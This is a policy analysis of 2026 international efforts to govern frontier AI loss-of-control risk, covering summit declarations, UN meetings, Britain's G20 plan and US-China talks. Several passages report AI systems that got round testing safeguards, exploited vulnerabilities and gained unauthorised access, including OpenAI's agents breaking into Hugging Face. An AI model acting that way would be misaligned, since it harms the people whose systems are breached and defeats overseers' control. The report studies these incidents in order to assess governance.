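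Governments negotiated the climate convention in a committee separate from the scientific panel. The General Assembly set up the committee in December 1990, and it finished in less than a year and a half. The United States refused binding targets in 1992, so the convention contained only an aim for developed countries to bring emissions back to their 1990 level. Binding caps came only in 1997 with the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified and which set no cap for China. Global emissions are now well above their 1990 level. A respected scientific panel and a convention that both countries joined therefore did not produce binding limits on either of them.

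The slow pace is another problem. Kyoto entered into force in 2005, seventeen years after the IPCC was founded. If AI followed the same timetable from August 2025, it would have a framework convention in 2029, agreed caps in 2034 and caps in force in 2042. The *AI 2040* scenario puts superintelligence in 2030 unless governments delay it.

AI negotiators would have some advantages over climate negotiators. Almost every economic activity releases greenhouse gases, while only a few companies train frontier models, and most of the computing power is in two countries. An event like the Hugging Face breach can also change governments' minds faster than a slow rise in temperature. Once talks began, these differences might shorten them considerably.

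The General Assembly could start such talks without American consent, and after a vote of 117 to 2, a majority might plausibly support doing so. The United States, however, took part in the climate negotiations and ratified the convention within months. An AI convention started over its objections might have well over a hundred parties and still lack the country with three quarters of the computing power.

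## Why did governments return to loss-of-control risk in autumn 2026, and what did they promise?

Governments took up loss of control four times in nine weeks in the autumn of 2026, but they did not open treaty talks. About twenty countries issued a joint call on 21 September, the UN Security Council met two days later, and meetings followed in Paris and in Bridgetown, Barbados. Governments were probably responding mainly to the Hugging Face breach that summer and to warnings from AI companies. Their promises cover testing, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms in more detail than any government text since Seoul. The promises set no common limit on frontier AI, and the United States and China did not join either of the two declarations.

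### The Call for Control

The first text was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Leaders and ministers from eighteen other countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This description fits the Hugging Face breach, although they did not name it. They then made three requests.

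They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, because only a government can make a test mandatory. A rule that applied only before release also might not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into other systems, because the company was still training and testing them at the time.

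The second request was for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

The third request matters most for a treaty. The leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together whenever a model crossed a capability threshold. No summit had described anything so close to the body a treaty would need. Its standards could turn into limits, and it would help countries check on each other. But the leaders did not mention penalties or propose that a developer stop work while the states met.

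Someone would also have to choose the thresholds. The leaders revived the Seoul ministers' idea of shared thresholds but set no new date. The thresholds would be based on capability, which Anthropic had struggled to judge even in its own models. The institution would therefore need much better tests than companies have now, or a cruder measure such as computation.

The word "explore" commits nobody to anything, but the Call for Control was an appeal to other governments, and it is the most ambitious proposal in the record so far. The main doubt is about who signed it. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The signatories have some leverage through ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, but they did not offer to use it.

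### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and convened a high-level meeting on AI on the 23rd for briefings and speeches. Unlike an AI summit, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast and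 accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.

Altman's rule for companies is close to what OpenAI and others had promised in Seoul, although OpenAI had since retreated from its pledge to pause. The standards and incident reports he requested from governments might reveal that a company had gone ahead without good evidence, but they would not stop it.

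Dario Amodei of Anthropic also had three requests. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models; and common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would restrict how people use AI, but not how powerful a model developers may build. It would require little of most governments, so it is a plausible first agreement. The request for verification could matter more in the long run, because any cap on training would depend on verification. The request also fits Anthropic's earlier argument that the necessary safeguards may require collective action.

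Neither executive's list included a cap on training, even though both had called for slower AI development before the meeting (ABC News, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio went further than they did and called for frontier AI licensing, which would let a government refuse permission (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. He was presumably giving his own view, because the UN panel he co-chairs may not recommend policy.

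The governments that replied disagreed about who should make the rules. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report, says the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The United States and China had their own objections.

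Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made the most definite promise. He agreed with the executives that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to make control of AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global standards.

### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

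The signatories committed to evaluating frontier models within a common framework, accepting responsibility for them, and sharing warnings. The table breaks these commitments into separate promises. None is legally binding, because the Paris Call is a declaration. Here, a "duty" is an unqualified promise to do something definite, an "intention" is a promise to work towards something or a statement that it would be desirable, and an "escape" is wording that lets a signatory decide when the promise applies.

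| Commitment | Promise | Made by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | Intention |
| Evaluation | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | All | Escape: only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Evaluation | Create a public repository of evaluation material | All | Duty |
| Responsibility | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | Duty, where standards exist |
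| Responsibility | Clarify in law who answers for large-scale damage | Governments | Intention |
| Responsibility | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Duty |
| Responsibility | Support evaluation by independent experts | Developers | Escape: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Responsibility | Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Duty, for operations "within their control" |
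| Responsibility | Work on clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | Intention |
| Warning | Share timely information on serious incidents | All | Intention |
| Warning | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | All | Intention |
| Warning | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Governments | Duty |

The strongest-sounding promise is "strict compliance" with national safety standards throughout a model's life. Its force depends on what each country requires, so it would demand little of a company in a country with few standards. The signatories added that national authorities would oversee compliance with the help of independent evaluators. But the developers' own paragraph makes independent evaluation optional, since it must be "appropriate" and consistent with existing practices, and a company that wanted to keep evaluators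 out could cite that wording.

The shutdown promise is more relevant to the Hugging Face breach because it applies during training and internal use. But a developer can shut down only the copies it controls, which excludes copies of an open model on other people's computers and any copy that a model has placed elsewhere. The developers also promised to build a shutdown switch without saying when they would use it. The Paris signatories praised the Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not repeat the companies' promise to stop work on a model whose risks they could not contain.

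The signatories made very cautious promises on incidents. They called rapid alert systems "essential" but only recognised the value of better reporting and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Altman had asked the Security Council for such reporting seven weeks earlier, and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, so the companies do not seem to have been the only obstacle.

Published copies of the text differ on one important word, "verification". In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out the word and lists fewer governments, so it is probably an earlier version and "verification" a late addition. The signatories did not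 explain in either version who would verify what.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines for its main promises, no shared risk limits and no penalties. Two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. Losing access to a large market would hurt any developer, but the signed declaration does not include this condition.

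### Who signed, and when

Published counts differ mostly because both declarations stayed open for new signatures. The figures for 20 November come from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The last row is Macron's own claim, from allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

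| Declaration | Date in 2026 | Governments | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Call for Control | 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | None | Stanciuc |
| Call for Control | 20 November | 32 countries and the Commission | None | Global Issues |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 6 | 10 | Prime Minister of Canada |
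| Paris Call | 10 November | 9 | 9 | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Paris Call | 20 November | 17 | 10 | Global Issues |
| Paris Call | 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 AI leaders | allAfrica |

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were the three governments that joined the list between 9 and 10 November. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which all signed the Seoul commitments, are on neither list, and neither is any Chinese company. The companies that signed the declaration include OpenAI and Anthropic, but a large share of frontier AI developers did not sign.

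### How Paris changed its mind

Macron hosted both Paris meetings, but the two texts have little in common. The 2025 statement did not mention loss of control, frontier models or the international network of AI safety institutes. The November 2026 text named loss of control, misaligned models, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it gave the network a role. It barely mentioned jobs, energy use and market concentration, which had filled much of the earlier text.

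The new text also had far fewer signatories. By 13 February 2025, 61 countries had signed the first Paris statement, while 18 leaders had signed the second, by Macron's count. Some of this drop reflects the size of the meetings, since the first was a large public summit and the second a gathering of about fifty people. But size does not explain why China, which signed in 2025, did not sign in 2026.

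The Paris Call also partly tests Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction that Washington would find talks limited to the most advanced models less threatening. It was limited in this way and left out the language on inclusion and the environment that the Americans had reportedly objected to. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States still did not sign. This counts against the prediction but does not settle it, because the signatories also called for a "regulatory framework" and praised the Security Council meeting, and either could have deterred Washington.

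Britain moved in the opposite direction from China, signing the 2026 Paris Call after refusing an earlier declaration. The new text deals with security far better than the earlier one, so Britain's signature is consistent with its official explanation for that refusal. It also weakens the suspicion that Britain simply follows Washington. The two countries had made the same choice on whether to sign the main declaration at all four AI summits, and they differed for the first time on the Paris Call.

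But Andy Burnham had been prime minister for only about four months, and the previous British government had signed the New Delhi declaration even though it was weak on the same points. New leadership and the events of the summer probably explain Britain's change of position better than a consistent standard does.

### Bridgetown and the one-year call

Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They did not plan a negotiated outcome. They kept military uses of AI off the agenda, as the General Assembly had done with its panel and dialogue.

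At the close, António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation of advanced models; and help for countries that could not manage this alone.

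Most of these could be parts of a framework convention, but the UN wanted something looser. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said beforehand. Countries would use the framework to build their own national safety systems. That would be useful, since low-income countries have only six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500, according to World Bank figures Gill cited. But the framework would put no limits on frontier developers beyond those set by their home governments.

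The deadline is also uncertain, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for a framework that no government has yet promised to negotiate. The deadline, a year after Bridgetown, falls in November 2027, about two months after the start of the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use that review to give the work a formal mandate.

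The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, went further. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and added that it had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Like Macron's proposal on market access, a condition of sale would give customers power over developers without waiting for a treaty. Barbados is too small a market to dictate terms alone, but a large group of buyers might be able to. The switch would not stop a model that escaped from a developer's own laboratory, because such a model could cause harm without being sold.

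The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share. Developing countries' interest in access therefore shaped even a summit called to discuss safety. But Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mottley reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

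### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20 may offer the best prospect of an agreement that includes both the United States and China, because both are members. Burnham first said in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain acting as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

He gave details on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government named the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and listed four guardrails:

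- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third guardrail is a form of verification. The first would rule out a system that its developer could not stop, but Burnham did not say what would happen to a developer whose system failed it. The details will depend on the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

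Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, makes this comparison and reports that Britain's first task will be to win consensus on technical standards. The comparison is partly helpful, because countries can adopt common standards through their own laws, which is much quicker than ratifying a treaty. But Brown's partners had all just suffered the same crisis, while the damage from AI incidents has so far been small and uneven.

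Britain is prioritising the international agreement over its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The previous government gave a similar reason for waiting in 2025. This makes Britain's signature on the Paris Call less meaningful, because "strict compliance" with national standards requires a country to have such standards. It also weakens Burnham's negotiating position, since he will be asking other governments to accept rules that Britain has not yet imposed at home.

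The larger obstacle is abroad. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judged that Britain could lead on guardrails against loss of control but needed the United States and China to take part. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that President Trump rejects global AI rules. Burnham could go ahead with a smaller group, but the result would be another Call for Control, with more funding but again without the United States and China.

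### Incidents, warnings or public pressure?

Of the possible causes, AI incidents have the strongest evidence. The New Delhi signatories did not use the word "risk" in February 2026, but by September governments were citing systems that had escaped their safeguards. Scientists had warned of this for years, and now it had happened to a company and there were victims. The Call for Control opens its case for action with these events.

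The comparison with New Delhi is imperfect, however, because India wanted a text that almost everyone would sign, including the United States, while the autumn declarations were written for a smaller group. Some governments in that group may have been just as worried in February but had no suitable text in which to say so. Part of the apparent return to loss of control therefore comes from a change in who wrote the declarations.

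Company warnings clearly mattered too, at least in Britain. Miliband gave them as his reason for acting, and Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he set out the guardrails. The Call for Control also cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives". This cause is hard to separate from the first, because the executives were partly reacting to the same incidents. Their main contribution may have been political, since a minister who proposes rules for an industry is harder to accuse of stifling it when its own leaders are asking for rules.

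By November, British officials also had a worry that did not depend on any incident. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

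A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that month made the subject more urgent. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. The attack cannot explain the G20 plan, which he had announced two months earlier, and it was a case of misuse rather than loss of control.

There is the least evidence for public pressure as a cause. Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham about loss of control, belongs to a parliamentary committee that had published a report on AI safety two weeks before, so British MPs were certainly pressing the issue. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. These figures show that politicians were interested, but not that voters had asked them to be. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call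 cites public opinion.

If incidents were the main cause, governments' attention may fade when the incidents do, as it faded after Bletchley. A worse incident could also push them much further than they went in 2026.

### The four tests

The table covers the two declarations and the two plans that governments have yet to negotiate. It leaves out Bridgetown's own Call to Action because that is mainly an appeal for investment.

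| Text or plan | Participation | Limits | Verification | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Neither power | A request for mandatory testing before release | A possible institution to enable it | None |
| Paris Call | Neither power | No common limit, only national standards | Independent evaluation, with escapes | None |
| Guterres's framework (proposed) | Open to all UN members | Standards not yet specified | Independent evaluation and oversight | None named |
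| Manchester Compact (planned) | Both are G20 members, but neither has agreed | Guardrails without a stated limit | Independent experts | None named |

Every row includes verification, which no earlier summit declaration did. Governments and companies now say that outsiders should check what developers do. Mandatory testing, if a government enacted it, would also be a condition for releasing a model.

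Participation has moved the other way. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the vague texts from Paris and New Delhi, but it has not joined any of the three multinational texts that address loss of control in detail: the Seoul ministerial statement, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The United States signed the Seoul statement under President Biden and has signed nothing similar since. After Seoul, there was too little evidence to conclude that participation falls as the demands rise. There is more evidence now, although changes of government and the choice of hosts explain some of the pattern.

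## Would the United States and China accept binding limits?

Neither government has accepted a binding limit on frontier AI. The United States opposes one, and in speeches in September 2026 President Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both international governance of AI and a pause in its development. China wants a global framework under the UN, but its proposals so far contain no cap on what developers may build. Yet in the same week as the American speeches, the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In November, according to the United States, their leaders also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. These promises are modest and nobody can check them, but they show that the United States will make commitments to China that it would refuse to make at the UN.

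### What the United States has rejected

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump likened people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming. He also refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Ten days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Trump answered on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ".

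Kratsios was more measured at the Security Council the next day. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports him saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

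He had made similar speeches before. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In New Delhi he objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Hugging Face breach therefore seems not to have changed the American position, even though both companies involved were American. Changing that position would probably take a far more damaging incident.

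Kratsios rejected a global structure and a pause together, but they are separate issues. A global structure determines who makes the rules, and a treaty negotiated directly with China would not need one. A pause would restrict development itself, so he would presumably object to it no matter who proposed it.

When Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to set up the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A limit that bound only American companies would threaten that lead, and one that bound both countries equally might too. Under a cap on training runs, America's much larger stock of AI chips would count for less, and Chinese developers could catch up to the cap. A freeze on new chips and data centres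 would protect the American lead much better, so China would be unlikely to accept it. Negotiators would have to find terms between the cap and the freeze.

The Trump administration does not object to government power over AI companies as such. In the same post, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them and singled out Amodei. Roytburg reports that the administration had already used its power against Anthropic, with the Pentagon labelling the company a supply-chain risk and the administration holding up the release of its Mythos model. A treaty that left enforcement to national governments would therefore suit this administration better than one with an international regulator, but it would give China less assurance.

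AI executives also signed an agreement at the White House that month. Because the companies made these promises to their own government and not under a treaty, China has no right to insist that anyone keep them. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would accept from another country.

### What the midterm elections could change

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Even so, a treaty would almost certainly need Republican votes. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

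If Trump wanted an AI treaty, he might get it ratified more easily than a Democratic president would. He could bring some Republican senators with him, and many Democrats might support limits anyway. President Obama had a harder task with the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, which the Senate approved by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans joining his party. This is a reason not to rule out a treaty in the next two years, but it depends on Trump changing his mind.

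An international agreement can also avoid the two-thirds rule if Congress approves it by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. The president would still have to negotiate the agreement first.

The new Congress can do more at home. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If Congress passed a licensing law for frontier developers, the United States could later propose to China a limit that it already applied to its own developers. American negotiators would also know what the limit cost and how well regulators could enforce it.

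### What China has supported

China voted for the members of the UN scientific panel and signed three of the four main summit declarations, but it has stayed out of every text that deals with loss of control in detail. The simplest explanation is that it avoids demanding texts. Its diplomats say instead that they object to small groups of countries writing rules for everyone else.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made this argument to the Security Council on 23 September. 尚 and 谭 report that he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, saying they force countries to choose sides, hold back developing countries and split the world into incompatible technical standards. He called such divisions a danger to global security. Without naming the United States, he also accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to the Jamaica Gleaner.

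Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, developing countries to have more say, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders to deal with AI's risks. He also wanted countries to be cautious with military AI, avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to people. His speech, as 尚 and 谭 report it, included no capability threshold, compute threshold or inspection system.

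The complaint about blocs could explain why China did not join the Call for Control, which Finland and Norway launched with mostly European partners. But the leaders who launched it asked all UN members to explore creating an international institution, and two days later Fu said he wanted something close to that. The complaint explains even less about Seoul, where the ministers came from nearly the same group of countries that China had joined at Bletchley. The complaint is probably sincere, since American controls on chip exports split the market and hurt China, but it also gives China a convenient reason to avoid texts it dislikes on other grounds.

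China has founded its own international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, when China also published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan supports the UN's panel and dialogue and calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, but it does not propose a cap on AI training. By September 2026 the organisation existed and was based in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. It could help countries that want Chinese technology and training, but it is a poor place to negotiate limits on frontier AI because the United States is very unlikely to join a body that China started.

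Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models. Xinhua reported that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made a similar plea at the same meeting, arguing that open tools spread control instead of concentrating it in a few companies or countries. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a rule requiring developers to withdraw dangerous models would conflict with China's policy. A cap on training would not, because it would apply before there was a model to publish.

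The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That is fair, but China has given up very little by taking this position. As long as the United States rejects UN governance, China can support a global framework without deciding what it would concede to get one. A request from other countries to inspect Chinese data centres would test that support, but so far nobody has made one that Beijing would have to accept or refuse.

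### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made most progress when talking only to each other. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials thought such talks could help Washington by revealing China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could presumably learn the same things about the United States. These selfish reasons for talking make the talks less dependent on goodwill.

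Economic officials held preparatory talks in New York on sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump and Xi then agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using it.

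The two governments described the deal in different terms and, in places, differed on its substance. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and used it in the name of the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred to AI throughout. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list those subjects.

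The trade commitments from the same summit were much more precise than the AI commitments, which had no quantities and only one date, for the next meeting. The White House said China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and both governments confirmed that they were working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments can evidently write specific terms when both want them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more encouraged because he thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders could.

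By mid-November, the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what a country should do after receiving an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two governments agreed on what to report and how to respond. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, for example, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in, and a warning from Washington would have helped only if Beijing trusted it.

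The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second version covers far fewer decisions, because many military decisions fall short of launching a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is consistent with what Fu told the Security Council in September, and it extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision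 to use nuclear weapons.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States is therefore already trying to limit frontier AI in China through export controls, without China's agreement.

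The United States could offer to relax those controls in return for a limit that both countries could verify, although Bessent gave no hint of such an offer. The offer may become less valuable to China over time. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can legally buy, while it tried to build its own. If China succeeds, it will need American chips less, and inspectors will find it harder to track Chinese computing power through foreign suppliers.

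### Opposing the UN and opposing limits

The table separates what each government has said about the UN from what it has said about particular commitments.

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN-led governance of AI | Rejects it | Wants the UN as the main channel |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Agreed with China | Agreed with the United States |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent |
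| Testing before release | Expects to compare methods with China | Not listed in its summary of the talks |
| A pause or cap on frontier AI | Rejects a pause | Has not proposed one |

The last row gives much less support than the first for the conclusion that China favours binding limits and the United States opposes them. China supports an institution that might one day set limits, but it has not said which limits it would abide by. The United States opposes the institution and a pause, but it has made bilateral promises that involve some restraint.

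A proposal made directly between the two countries would answer the American complaint about sovereignty, but not Trump's concern about the lead, which is harder to address. A proposal at the UN would suit China's stated preferences but almost certainly fail in Washington. The best opening is therefore a bilateral agreement that other countries could join later, although China has complained about exclusive groups and might not want to be seen writing rules for everyone with the other superpower.

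The bilateral commitments still do poorly on the four tests. Both powers take part, which was not true of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. The military pledge restricts how armed forces use AI, but it does not limit training or releasing a model. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance or a penalty for a breach. Their public statements are political commitments, like a summit declaration, and there is no sign that either government meant to create a legal duty.

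### Can either country block a treaty?

There is a strong case that either country could block a binding AI treaty. No state has to join a treaty, and both countries can veto a binding decision of the Security Council. A treaty without the United States would leave out about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If only China refused, a treaty could still cover most of that computing power, so China's ability to block one depends largely on American politics. American senators would be very unlikely to accept limits that did not bind their main rival.

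Other countries could put pressure on companies instead. After the UN meetings in September, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude AI companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. If a large enough group of markets did this, American developers might change how they behave even if the United States did not sign a treaty. But the Trump administration could retaliate. Vice President Vance has already warned foreign governments, in his Paris speech, against tightening rules on American technology companies. Exclusion would also do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

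The main argument that they might is that great powers have accepted limits before, when each feared the other's weapons or accidents more than it valued its own freedom to act. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a treaty to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they limited missile defences. Either country could have blocked any of these agreements, but both accepted them because they served both countries' interests.

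That reply is more convincing about what is possible than about what is likely soon. Trump and Xi do not appear equally afraid. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a reposted Manila Times report, describes Trump as repeatedly dismissing the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. American officials do fear Chinese AI, but they have concluded that the answer is to stay ahead. Staying ahead is more attractive to a country that believes its lead is large. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers, so the United States had less of a lead to lose by agreeing to limits.

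Washington may be overestimating how much time its lead provides. Bessent's estimate that China is "probably many years behind" was about chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that the U.S. lead in AI models was only about six months. A government that believed its lead was that short might decide that a verified limit was safer than a race it could lose, or it might race harder. The choice would probably depend on whether it thought China would keep the bargain, and the two countries have no inspections to help it judge.

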